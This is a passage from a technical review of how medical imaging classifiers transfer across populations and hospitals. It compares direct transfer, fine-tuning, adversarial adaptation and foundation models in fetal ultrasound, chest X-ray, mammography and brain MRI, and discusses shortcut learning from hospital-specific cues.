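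Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in performance under direct transfer to the ethnic difference between the mostly Caucasian source data and the Korean patients. Their finding that fine-tuning reverses the drop does not depend on that explanation, because fine-tuning fits the network to whatever distinguishes the local scans, including the scanner and the local way of diagnosing MCI. This is an advantage for a hospital that only wants a working classifier, but it also means that successful fine-tuning cannot show which difference caused the drop.

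## Fine-tuning results in ultrasound, chest X-ray and mammography

If most of what a network learns from scans holds for any population, fine-tuning should also work beyond brain scans. Researchers have tried it on fetal ultrasound images from five African countries, chest X-rays from Nigeria and mammograms from Australia. Some fine-tuned on data from a handful of patients and others on data from thousands, and not all ran the comparisons needed to tell what caused an improvement.

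### Fetal ultrasound: Spain to five African countries

During a pregnancy scan, a sonographer must capture standard views of the fetus, called planes, from which doctors measure its growth. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, trained a network to recognise which plane an image shows: the head, abdomen, femur (thigh bone), thorax (chest) or something else. The researchers want the network, which does not make diagnoses, to help staff take usable images in countries with too few obstetricians.

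The source cohort was 1,792 women scanned at two Barcelona hospitals. The researchers set half of them aside for testing and trained on up to 4,000 images from the rest. Without any changes, the network then worked well in Denmark. On images from 1,008 women at four hospitals, its AUC passed 0.95 once it had trained on more than 500 Spanish images. (With several planes to choose from, this AUC is an average of one AUC per plane, each comparing that plane with all the others.)

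The Spanish network did worse, and less consistently, in Egypt, Algeria, Uganda, Ghana and Malawi. Each country supplied 75 or 100 images from 25 women. The researchers tested on half of the women, which left at most 12 per country for fine-tuning. They retrained the last four layers of the Spanish network on those women's images and froze the rest. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the local images alone. The table gives the best AUCs.

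| Country | Ultrasound machine | Planes tested | Local women only | Fine-tuned from Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Mindray | 4 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| Egypt | GE | 4 | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| Algeria | GE | 4 | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Uganda | Siemens | 3 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Ghana | Edan | 3 | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Fine-tuning reached its best result with images from about four to six women per country, or 12 to 24 images. It added little in Uganda and Ghana, probably because those hospitals had collected no thorax images. The thorax was the hardest plane to identify, and networks trained only on images from local women usually misclassified it as the brain or as "other".

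Algeria is the only African country for which the paper gives a score for all three versions of the network. The unchanged Spanish network scored 0.979 (± 0.019), a network trained only on images of local women scored 0.903, and the fine-tuned network scored 0.998. Starting from the Spanish network therefore added about 0.095 over local training alone, while fine-tuning on Algerian images added about 0.019 over the unchanged network, no more than the variation in that network's score. Algeria was also the easiest case, since its hospitals used one of the same GE machine models as the Barcelona hospitals.

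Sendra-Balcells and colleagues also compared different starting networks, which Wee and colleagues did not do in their Singapore study. They fine-tuned each network on images from the same African women. One network had trained only on ImageNet photographs, and the others had trained on between 125 and 4,000 Spanish ultrasound images. Performance in Africa rose steadily with the number of Spanish images, so the networks learned something about fetal ultrasound from the Spanish data that they could not learn from photographs.

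### What the Spanish network scored without adaptation

The study's best-known result is a recall of 0.92 ± 0.04 across the African centres after fine-tuning on images from eight women per country. Recall, or sensitivity, here means the share of images of a given plane that the network assigns to that plane, averaged over the planes. The paper shows the recall of the unchanged Spanish network only in a chart, but the Spanish and African images are both public, and two other groups have since reported figures.

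In *Generative Diffusion Model Bootstraps Zero-shot Classification of Fetal Ultrasound Images*, Wang, Whelan and colleagues (2024) trained several networks on 6,148 Spanish images and tested them on 233 African ones. In *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, Barrientos, Du and Dvornek (2026) trained on 7,129 Spanish images and tested on all 450 African ones. One of their networks, FetalCLIP, was pretrained on 207,943 captioned fetal ultrasound images. Neither group adapted the networks below to African patients.

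| Network | Layers trained on Spanish images | Tested by | Recall on African images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | All | Wang, Whelan and colleagues | 0.62 |
| DenseNet-169, with randomly rotated and flipped images | All | Wang, Whelan and colleagues | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | Last only | Barrientos and colleagues | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | All | Barrientos and colleagues | 0.89 |
| FetalCLIP | Last only | Barrientos and colleagues | 0.97 |
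| FetalCLIP | All | Barrientos and colleagues | 0.65 |

Sendra-Balcells and colleagues used DenseNet-169. If its recall without adaptation was about 0.62 to 0.68, then fine-tuning on data from eight local women per country raised it by 0.24 to 0.30. But ResNet-50, an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet, came within 0.03 of the fine-tuned result without any African cases. The drop in performance from Spain to Africa therefore depends heavily on how the developers built and trained the source network, as well as on the patients and machines.

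Part of the difference between the two groups' figures probably comes from the "other" category, which is the largest in the Spanish data and absent from the African set. The plain DenseNet-169 had a recall of 0.62 but a precision of 0.96, so its plane predictions were almost always right. A network gets that combination if it puts most of the images it misses into "other". Barrientos and colleagues masked the outputs for the two categories missing from the African set, which left little opportunity for that mistake. A hospital could do the same without retraining the network.

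The missing category also affects the fine-tuning result. The African centres had no "other" images, so Sendra-Balcells and colleagues used Spanish ones. The network could have learned to label images that look like they came from a Spanish machine as "other" and images with a local look as one of the named planes. That shortcut would raise recall on African test images but fail in an African clinic, where sonographers take many images that show no standard plane.

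Wang, Whelan and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on African images alone, using 217 images from 61 women. Its recall was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the same design trained only on Spanish images and 0.92 for both sets together. Adding more than 6,000 Spanish images to the African ones raised accuracy only from 91.4% to 92.3%, a net gain of two correct classifications on the 233 test images. The training and test sets seem to share a few women, because they total 127 women and the dataset has only 125, so the figure for African training is probably slightly too high.

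### Chest X-ray: three source populations and one Nigerian hospital

The Nigerian studies report far larger losses and gains. Musa, Adamu and colleagues collected 6,345 X-rays from Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital for *Analyzing Cross-Population Domain Shift in Chest X-Ray Image Classification* (2024). Three physicians labelled 2,340 as tuberculosis, 1,445 as pneumonia and 2,560 as normal. The researchers trained three DenseNet-201 networks, one each on 5,863 X-rays from Guangzhou, China; 18,000 from Hanoi, Vietnam; and about 3,900 assembled by a team in Doha, Qatar. Each network started from ImageNet weights with its early layers frozen.

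Their adaptation method goes beyond ordinary fine-tuning because it keeps the source scans in training. It also adds a second network, the discriminator, which tries to guess from the features whether a scan came from the source hospital or from Nigeria. The main network learns to classify the scans while making that guess as hard as possible, on the theory that features which don't reveal the hospital will work in both places. Musa, Prasad and Hernandez (2025), in *Addressing cross-population domain shift in chest X-ray classification*, a longer account of the work, give the quantity that training minimises:

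L = L_source + λ·L_target + β·(L_adv + L_fool).

L_source and L_target are the classification errors on the labelled source and target scans, L_adv is the discriminator's error, and L_fool is large when the discriminator correctly identifies Nigerian scans. The constants λ and β set how much each part counts. A hospital using this method needs the source scans as well as the source network's weights.

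| Source | Accuracy at home | Unchanged in Nigeria | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 79.6% | 62.5% | 81.9% |
| Hanoi | 96.3% | 66.0% | 89.4% |
| Doha | 94.9% | 71.7% | 88.7% |

The AUC in Nigeria rose from 0.65–0.73 to 0.92–0.94. These gains from adaptation are among the largest in the field, but the papers leave serious doubts about what the AUCs measure.

The Guangzhou and Doha collections have no tuberculosis category. Tuberculosis cases make up 37% of the Nigerian set, and a network trained without them will get nearly all of them wrong, so its accuracy there could hardly exceed 63%. The Guangzhou network scored 62.5%, which would require near-perfect answers on every other image, and the Doha network scored 71.7%, which is above that limit. The researchers may have tested these networks on a narrower set of images, in which case the scores before and after adaptation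 could refer to different tasks. The Hanoi collection includes both diseases, so the Hanoi network's rise from 66.0% to 89.4% is the most credible of the three.

The number of local scans used for adaptation is also unclear. Musa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they used 80% of the Nigerian images for adaptation and 20% for testing. The 2025 article reports the reverse split, but every score is identical. The gains therefore came from either about 5,100 local X-rays or about 1,300.

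The most important doubt is whether adaptation worked better than training on the Nigerian images alone. Both papers also report an accuracy of 90.1% and an AUC of 0.96, but they label this result differently. The 2024 paper labels it "Nigeria" and describes a network trained on the Nigerian images. If so, local training alone did at least as well as adaptation from any of the three sources, and the foreign X-rays did not help. The 2025 article attributes the same numbers to adaptation from all three sources combined. In that case, the researchers never reported a network trained only on Nigerian scans, so it is unknown whether the foreign scans helped. The 2025 article also gives 87.29% and 89.75% as precision and F1-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) in one table, and as sensitivity and specificity in another.

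The conference's published reviews of the 2024 paper raise some of the same concerns. One reviewer asked which Nigerian images the researchers had used for adaptation and whether they had also tested on them. Another asked how well the method would work with a much smaller Nigerian sample, which is what most hospitals have. After reading the researchers' reply, all three reviewers recommended rejection, but the conference published the paper.

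The 2025 article added comparisons with other methods but did not vary the number of Nigerian images. Three of those methods use the target hospital's images but not its diagnoses. They reached accuracies of 86.8%, 88.0% and 93.0%, compared with 90.1% for the researchers' own method. If these figures hold, most of the improvement was possible without Nigerian diagnoses.

Adversarial adaptation has achieved much less elsewhere. *Deploying deep learning models on unseen medical imaging using adversarial domain adaptation* (2022) tested it on lung opacities in chest X-rays. Without adaptation, the average AUC was 0.781 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.714 at outside hospitals. Adaptation raised the outside AUC by 0.016, recovering about a quarter of the loss. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026)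 covered 50 studies and put the typical loss on an unseen population at 10–25% and the typical gain from adaptation at 5–15%. By that standard, the gains of 17 to 23 percentage points in Nigeria are unusually large. The review concluded that external validation rarely supports the reported gains.

### Mammography: New York to South Australia

The clearest test outside brain imaging comes from breast screening. A team at New York University (NYU) released a mammography classifier, with its weights, in two versions. The image-only version takes the four standard X-ray views of a woman's breasts. The other also takes heatmaps that mark suspicious patches in each view. A separate network, trained on lesions that NYU radiologists outlined by hand, produces the heatmaps.

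Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier on data from South Australia's public screening programme, as described in *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*. Their study included 3,160 women with lesions confirmed by biopsy or surgery and 3,240 age-matched women without cancer. They used 70% of the women, about 4,500, for training. They retrained the classifier but not the heatmap network, because no local radiologist had outlined lesions. The table gives the AUCs for telling cancer from benign lesions and healthy breasts.

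| Version | New York women | South Australia, unchanged | South Australia, from scratch | South Australia, retrained from NYU weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
| Images and heatmaps | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

For the image-only version, retraining recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The 95% confidence intervals of the three South Australian results do not overlap, so both the New York weights and the local training data clearly helped. Training from scratch on data from about 4,500 women produced a worse network than using the New York network unchanged. A cancer can occupy a tiny part of a very large image, and a yes-or-no label for each woman does not show where it is.

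The version with heatmaps lost less performance in Australia and gained less from retraining, and its three results are hard to tell apart because their confidence intervals overlap so much. Starting from New York weights no longer seemed to matter, but even the network trained "from scratch" used New York data indirectly, because its heatmaps came from a network trained in New York.

The researchers also found that the unchanged classifier did better when they shrank the Australian images to about the size of the New York ones. A hospital should check for differences like this before it spends money on labelling, because the fix costs nothing.

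The 2025 document calls the retrained classifier unsuitable as a stand-alone reader for this population, and nobody has put it into clinical use. With the threshold set to catch over 90% of cancers, the best version had a specificity of 59.9%, so it would wrongly flag about 400 of every 1,000 healthy women. The test was also easier than real screening, since the researchers had excluded healthy women with implants, breast symptoms or an earlier biopsy. The document recommends that hospitals test and adapt such models on local data, but notes that this requires the original weights, which developers do not usually release.

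About 4,500 women is far more than "limited local data" usually means. Older work suggests that some mammography networks need far fewer patients. In *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* (2019), the researchers fine-tuned four networks on INbreast, a public set of digital mammograms. With 20 patients the AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, and with all 72 training patients every network reached 0.95. These AUCs count each image separately, and the test set came from the same small collection, so they probably overstate how well a network fine-tuned on 20 patients would perform in a screening programme.

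### Where fine-tuning gained most

Two of these studies compared direct transfer, fine-tuning and training on local images alone in the same patients: Sendra-Balcells and colleagues for fetal ultrasound, and Condon and colleagues for mammography. Lee and colleagues did the same for Korean brain scans. Wang, Whelan and colleagues compared direct transfer with local training, but trained on the two populations together instead of fine-tuning. The Nigerian studies compared direct transfer with adaptation, and it is unclear whether they also trained a network on local images alone.

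The gain from local training was usually largest where the unchanged network had done worst. In South Australia, the image-only classifier started at 0.758 and gained 0.066, while the heatmap version started at 0.845 and gained 0.018. In the 2022 study of lung opacities, San Juan gained 0.044 from adaptation, against an average of 0.016, and the researchers observed that the populations where performance had dropped most tended to benefit most. This is partly because a network near the top of the scale has little room to improve. A large gain can therefore be a sign of a poor starting network. A hospital that imported the DenseNet-169 with a recall of 0.62 could report a large improvement from fine-tuning and still end up no better than one that had imported FetalCLIP and used it unchanged.

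The number of local cases needed seems to depend on how closely the local task matches the source task. A femur looks much the same in Blantyre and Barcelona, and both hospitals use the label in the same way, so the network only had to adapt to a different machine. Scans from a few women were enough. In Nigeria, two of the three source networks had no category for one of the two diseases, and correcting for differences in scanners or anatomy could not have added one. Much of the gain from adapting those two networks may have come from ordinary training on a new disease, which requires many labelled cases.

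Local labels matter because fine-tuning fits the network to what local doctors recorded. In South Australia, nearly every cancer label came from surgically removed tissue. In Nigeria, the labels were physicians' judgements, and the same physicians labelled the training and test data. Some of the measured gain in accuracy there could therefore come from the network learning those physicians' habits, including their mistakes.

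A second Australian mammography study gives some direct evidence about labels. *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context* (2024) retrained four American classifiers on Australian mammograms and tested them on all cases and on a subset where radiologists' readings agreed closely. Retraining one of them, GMIC, raised its AUC from 0.824 to 0.883 on all cases and from 0.865 to 0.910 on the subset, so the gain was smaller on the subset (0.045 against 0.059). GMIC scored higher on the subset even before retraining, which suggests that those cases were easier. Separating the effect of label reliability from that of case difficulty would take a test that trains networks on reliable or unreliable labels and scores them on the same patients, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or follow-up.

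## The case for a broadly trained model used without local retraining

In the comparison by Barrientos and colleagues, the ultrasound network FetalCLIP recognised fetal planes on African images with a recall of 0.97, without any adjustment on African patients. Supporters of broad training think many transfers could work this way. They argue that a classifier loses accuracy in a new population because its developers trained it on too narrow a set of patients and machines, and that developers can fix this once for every hospital by making the original training data more varied.

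A network trained on scans from one hospital can learn a cue that works only there, such as the contrast of one scanner, because training keeps any feature that reduces errors. If the scans come from 200 hospitals, that cue misleads the network at some of them, so training tends to weaken it and keep features that work everywhere, such as a shrunken hippocampus. The network should then also work at a hospital in a new country, but only if the training scans vary in the way that the new hospital differs. Scans from 200 hospitals with mostly white patients vary widely in the scanners used but much less in anatomy.

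Using the model without retraining also leaves all the local cases available for testing. If a hospital has 200 diagnosed patients, half of whom have the disease, and keeps 40 for testing after fine-tuning, it measures sensitivity on about 20 people. With a true sensitivity of 85%, the measured value could fall anywhere between about 69% and 100%. If the hospital skips fine-tuning, it can test on all 100 people with the disease, and the range narrows to between 78% and 92%.

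Fine-tuning can also damage a good network. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, point out that large general-purpose pretrained networks can lose earlier abilities when developers update them with new data. For example, FetalCLIP's recall on African images fell to 0.65 when researchers retrained all its layers on Spanish images instead of only the last layer.

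### From more than 200 sites to Beijing

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, tested this argument directly in Alzheimer's disease. They ran a classifier their team had published in 2022, with its weights unchanged, on a cohort of Han Chinese people in Beijing.

The team had built the classifier in two stages. They first trained a network to tell a person's sex from a brain scan, using 85,721 scans of 50,876 people from 34 datasets and more than 217 sites or scanners. They chose sex because almost every dataset records it, so they could use scans of healthy people and of patients with all kinds of brain disorders. The network was right for 94.9% of scans in datasets that it had not trained on. The team then kept the weights of the network's earliest block and put simpler layers on top, which cut the number of weights from 54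 million to 10 million. They trained the result to recognise Alzheimer's disease on 6,857 ADNI scans from 380 patients and 698 controls.

The network took maps of grey-matter density and volume as input, which software computed from each scan and aligned to a standard brain. This preprocessing probably removes some scanner differences, and networks that the team trained on raw scans did slightly worse.

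The pretraining was less varied than the number of sites suggests. Three collections supplied about 79% of the scans: an American study of adolescents, the UK Biobank and ADNI. Lu, Chen and colleagues describe the people whose scans trained the model as mainly non-Latino white North Americans. The network learned about brains in general from a broader set of scans, but every Alzheimer's diagnosis in the second stage came from ADNI, a narrow source.

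The table compares the Beijing result with the team's earlier tests. The cohorts are ADNI sites held out of training, an Australian study of ageing (AIBL), a British dementia study (MIRIAD), an American study (OASIS), and the Beijing cohort (SILCODE). The threshold was 0.50 everywhere except in Beijing, where it was 0.38.

| Test cohort | Scans of patients / controls | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
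|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, held-out sites | 2,186 / 4,671 | 0.963 | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| AIBL, Australia | 115 / 554 | 0.966 | 88.1% | 95.8% |
| MIRIAD, Britain | 409 / 235 | 0.994 | 89.7% | 100% |
| OASIS, United States | 137 / 986 | 0.976 | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| SILCODE, Beijing | 125 / 348 | 0.913 | 95.2% | 85.6% |

An AUC of 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.883 to 0.940) is good for a classifier trained without data from the local patients or their scanner, but it is at least 0.05 below every earlier result. The classifier ranked the control above the patient in about 9% of patient-control pairs in Beijing, compared with less than 4% elsewhere.

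The AUC is based on 473 of the study's 1,105 scans, although summaries often cite the full set and its 722 participants. The other scans came from people with MCI, or with memory complaints but normal test results. Some people contributed several scans, and using only each person's last scan gave an AUC of 0.909.

### The threshold and the scores in Beijing

The 95.2% sensitivity depended partly on local data. Lu, Chen and colleagues chose the 0.38 threshold because it maximized Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on the Beijing scans, then reported sensitivity and specificity on those same scans. The weights stayed fixed, but the threshold was fitted to the test labels, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

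The usual threshold of 0.50 would have given a lower sensitivity in Beijing than 0.38 did. Patients' scores there averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 17% of patients would fall below 0.50, for a sensitivity of about 83%. The same approximation gives 93% at 0.38, where the true figure was 95.2%, so 83% is probably a little low. Specificity would rise above 85.6%, but by no more than sensitivity fell, because 0.38 already gave the largest possible sum of the two. A sensitivity in the eighties would match most of the Western tests. The apparent improvement in Beijing therefore comes from the threshold, and a hospital that wanted the same sensitivity would need some labelled local cases to find its own threshold.

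The classifier's scores were also too high on average. Controls averaged 0.21 and patients 0.72, so the 473 scores add up to about 163 expected cases of Alzheimer's disease, compared with 125 actual cases. Part of the excess may come from a difference in prevalence, since patients made up 32% of the ADNI training scans and 26% of the Beijing scans. Lu, Chen and colleagues warn against reading the score as a precise probability before recalibration. Recalibration requires local labels but doesn't change the model's weights.

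### Age, severity and the missing comparison

Lu, Chen and colleagues think age is the most likely reason for the lower AUC. The Beijing participants averaged about 67 years old and the ADNI training participants 76. When the researchers selected Beijing patients and controls whose ages matched the corresponding ADNI groups, the AUC rose to 0.962, almost the same as in ADNI. But the subset was small, and its confidence interval (0.917 to 0.992) overlaps the one for the full sample. If age is the reason, the classifier works well for Chinese people in their seventies and less well for younger ones, and a memory clinic that sees many people in their sixties should expect an AUC closer to 0.91.

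The Beijing test was probably easier because its Alzheimer's patients were more severely impaired. They needed a score of at least 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, whereas ADNI also admits patients at 0.5, which marks very mild impairment. The Beijing patients averaged 17.0 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, while the ADNI patients whom Bae and colleagues selected averaged 23.0. More advanced disease usually leaves more visible damage, so the fall in AUC from ADNI to Beijing may understate how much it would fall on equally mild patients.

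The study also didn't compare the classifier with a locally trained or fine-tuned network. The researchers explain that data from a single site made it hard to fine-tune and test at the same time, and they recommend fine-tuning on larger multicentre datasets. Nor did they test an otherwise identical network, without the 85,721-scan pretraining, on the Beijing participants. The classifier works reasonably well in Beijing, but the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have improved it or how much of its performance came from broad pretraining.

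The follow-up data are better evidence that the scores reflect the disease. The researchers followed 474 people who did not have Alzheimer's disease at their first scan, for up to 167 months. Sixty developed it, 52 of whom had scored 0.38 or above at the start. Among people who began with MCI, 49 of the 82 with high scores progressed, compared with 8 of the 42 with low scores. But 125 of the 177 people with high scores did not progress during the study, so a high score is a reason to monitor someone closely but is far from enough for a diagnosis. The link with blood markers was much weaker. Across all participants, scores rose only slightly with p-tau 217, a blood protein that tracks Alzheimer's pathology (standardised coefficient 0.09).

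The 2025 preprint *Interpretable MRI-Based Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Risk and Progression* claimed "robust cross-ethnic generalization". The published article refers mostly to an independent Chinese cohort, which is a safer description because that cohort, SILCODE, differs from ADNI in age, severity and scanner as well as ethnicity.

### Networks trained on one cohort

Bae and colleagues tested transfer without broad training. Their network started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs and was then trained on 312 people from a single cohort, either ADNI or the Korean hospital. Its inputs were 30 slices through the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, along with each person's age and sex.

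Bae and colleagues concluded that their networks generalise and that the training population did not affect performance, citing a p-value of 0.17 from a comparison of the ADNI-trained network on Koreans (AUC 0.88) with the Korean-trained network on ADNI participants (AUC 0.89). This comparison can miss a loss in performance that both networks share. Each network's drop between its own population and the other is more informative, although it also reflects how hard each cohort is to classify. The ADNI-trained network's drop in AUC was statistically significant (p = 0.005). The Korean-trained network's was not (p = 0.28), but its sensitivity fell from 0.85 to 0.79 (p = 0.01).

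The largest fall was in the ADNI-trained network's sensitivity. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), mainly because the five home results were so scattered, but that is little reassurance to a hospital given how many more patients the network missed abroad. A poorly chosen threshold cannot explain the fall. Bae and colleagues used Youden's index on each test set, so the sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.89 on Koreans already had the highest sum the network could reach at any threshold, including the ADNI one. A small part of the fall is probably an artefact of this method, because a threshold fitted to the 78 people in the home test set benefits more from chance than one fitted to the 390 people in the Korean cohort.

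Hoang and Kim (2025), in *High-generalizability Deep Learning Framework for Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment Progression*, also trained on ADNI and tested on Koreans, from a dementia cohort in Gwangju. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.3% for separating normal people from those with MCI, but only from 78.2% to 76.1% for separating people with MCI who developed Alzheimer's disease within three years from those who did not. The second loss may be smaller because clinics probably agree more closely on who has progressed to dementia than on who has mild impairment. The size of either loss is uncertain, because Hoang and Kim give only accuracy for the Korean cohort, and accuracy depends on the mix of patients. Lee and colleagues, also starting from ADNI, found a significant drop on their small Korean dataset.

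The difference between the 0.913 in Beijing and the 0.88 in Korea may not come from broad pretraining, because the two cohorts had different patients and the Beijing patients were slightly more impaired. A fair comparison would run both networks on the same people. The broad classifier's weights are public, so a Korean hospital could do this with its existing scans.

### Foundation models

A foundation model extends broad pretraining. Developers train a large network on a huge collection of images without targeting a particular diagnosis, and others then build classifiers on it. Few hospitals can label a million images, so the training is usually self-supervised, meaning the network learns from a task built from the images themselves.

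RETFound, a much-tested foundation model for images of the retina, learned by masked autoencoding. The computer cuts each image into small square patches and hides many of them. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into features. Another part, the decoder, tries to redraw the hidden patches from those features. The training error is

L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖², summed over the patches i in M,

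where M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ holds the true pixels of patch i, and x̂ᵢ holds the network's guess. A network cannot redraw a hidden stretch of blood vessel well unless its features capture how vessels branch and taper, and no doctor has to label anything. Afterwards the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

An encoder only produces features, so a further step is needed to turn them into a diagnosis. If the developers train a small classifier on source patients, a hospital can use the system unchanged, as with FetalCLIP. If the hospital trains the classifier itself, the encoder's weights stay fixed but some local cases go into training. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, which compares models for grading diabetic damage to the retina, used a method with no weights to train. It finds the five labelled images whose features are most similar to those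 of the new image and takes a vote of their labels, with closer images counting for more. A hospital using this method would still need labelled images to search.

Chest X-ray research offers some evidence that broad training helps on unfamiliar patients. *RoentMod* trained a classifier on one American collection, NIH CXR-14, together with artificially altered X-rays. The classifier outperformed foundation models trained on much larger cohorts when tested on held-out X-rays from the same collection. Models trained on the larger cohorts did better on outside data, including the Spanish collection PadChest, so choosing a model by its results on the NIH collection would have favored the wrong one for use elsewhere.

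*A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) reports similar strengths for TANGERINE, a model pretrained on chest CT scans. A small classifier trained on TANGERINE's frozen features using a Turkish collection achieved the second-highest AUC of the models compared when tested on an American collection. However, retraining the whole network gave better results across the tasks, especially for cancer.

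For brain MRI, *GenFAR* (2026) tested features learned from 49,246 scans in many cohorts on the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American study that deliberately recruited several ethnic groups. A small predictor trained on these features did better than a network trained directly on MESA scans, and its advantage was greatest when few MESA participants were available for training. A hospital with few cases is in the same situation, although it would still need some of them to train the predictor.

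A specialised foundation model can have less of an advantage than its size suggests. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation* (2025) compared RETFound with three ordinary networks after fine-tuning. With the full datasets, results for eye diseases were largely the same. With 500 images or fewer, RETFound was clearly better than two of the networks at detecting diabetic retinopathy, but the third, SwinV2, did about as well. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a critical review, finds RETFound's advantage clearest when labels are scarce and smaller or absent when they are plentiful.

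Adding sources does not guarantee an improvement. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained five kinds of network on two collections of retinal photographs together and tested them on a third. The average AUC was 0.695, which was 0.034 higher than training on the less suitable collection alone but 0.048 lower than training on the better one. Pooling still has some value, because a hospital rarely knows in advance which source will suit its patients. Every approach scored about 0.49 on one collection, G1020, no better than guessing. Two datasets are far fewer than 217 sites, so the result is stronger evidence against casual pooling than against broad pretraining.

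### Patients who are rare in the pretraining data

The strongest claim for foundation models is that they work on groups who hardly appear in their training data. The evidence is thin, partly because a large training set can still come from few places. RETFound was trained on 904,170 colour photographs of the retina and 736,442 cross-sectional scans. According to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, about 90% of the photographs came from a single source, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

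RETFound predicted stroke less accurately on data from outside Moorfields. *Artificial intelligence in stroke risk assessment and management via retinal imaging*, a review, reports an AUC of 0.75 on AlzEye, a dataset that also comes from Moorfields. On the UK Biobank, which recruited volunteers across Britain, the AUC was 0.59 with photographs and 0.56 with cross-sectional scans. The review suggests that overfitting and reliance on misleading cues may explain the drop. Biobank volunteers are also healthier than hospital patients, which makes the task harder. Because the AUC fell this far within one country, there is little reason to expect RETFound to predict stroke well in another. It did much better on eye diseases, whose signs are visible in the image.

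Researchers have begun testing on a wider range of patients. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, compared three retinal foundation models on datasets from China, Brazil, India and France. The Chinese images were of infants, while the pretraining images were all of adults. Such tests are useful to a hospital in one of those countries, but they cannot separate the effects of ethnicity from those of cameras and clinics, and they provide little evidence about minorities within a country.

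In *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*, Shin and Marshall (2025) found that one of two frozen models, CXR-Foundation, gave very stable results across the two chest X-ray datasets. Both datasets are American, so this is stronger evidence of stability across hospitals than across populations.

*From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) divides its patients by race. Its test set has 9,956 white, 2,031 Asian and 879 Black patients, enough to compare common findings across groups. Its validation set has only nine scans from eight Black patients. None of these scans shows pneumonia, and none is free of findings. A developer who used this set to choose between models would learn very little about how well they read Black patients' X-rays.

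The choice of measure matters as much as the number of patients. *OphMAE* (2026) evaluated a retinal foundation model separately for non-Hispanic Black patients (20% of the sample) and non-Hispanic white patients (44%). It focused on the false positive rate, the share of healthy people who get a false alarm, because the model is intended for early screening. Unequal false alarm rates are harmful, but a model with equal rates can still miss far more disease in one group. The ADNI-trained network of Bae and colleagues came close to this pattern in Korea.

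### When pooled hospitals hide a shortcut

Critics of broad training object that a network trained on data pooled from many hospitals can learn to recognise the hospital. If most of the cancer slides come from a specialist centre and most of the benign slides from general hospitals, a network that can tell the centres apart will classify most of these slides correctly without using any features of the tissue. If the developers split the collection at random, the test set contains the same hospitals in roughly the same proportions, so the shortcut works there too.

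*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) measured how strong such a cue can be, using a public set of children's chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. The researchers trained a classifier on file properties alone, including image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992 within the training pool but 0.496, which is chance level, on the official test set. The files for the two diagnoses had been processed differently, so a network that picked up on the difference would have scored well on a random split of the pool.

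Testing at an outside hospital is the usual safeguard, but it can fail. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined networks whose developers had taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from separate sources, and found that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts. The researchers warn that external data may contain the same shortcuts, in which case an external test will not expose them.

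Foundation models retain information about hospitals. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 of them with PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 image patches from tissue slides, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They trained a simple classifier on each model's features to identify the centre, and HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that it succeeded for most patches with every model. In several models, the features grouped patches more by centre than by biology. The researchers also deliberately tied diagnoses to particular centres, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that errors increased as the models gained access to these technical cues.

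That last experiment is important because being able to identify the hospital from a classifier's features does not prove that the classifier relies on that information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) illustrates this with brain MRI, using untrained networks as controls. If the site can be identified even from the features of a network with random weights, then identifying it from a trained model's features is little evidence of what that model learned. Whether diagnoses change when the site does matters more in practice.

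According to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, all 20 models in the PathoROB evaluation had shortcomings, but larger models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust. Broad training therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it. The type of pretraining data also matters. *Source Matters* compared networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. The two groups classified chest X-rays and CT scans about as well as each other, but the ImageNet networks were much more prone to rely on misleading cues that the researchers had planted or found in the data.

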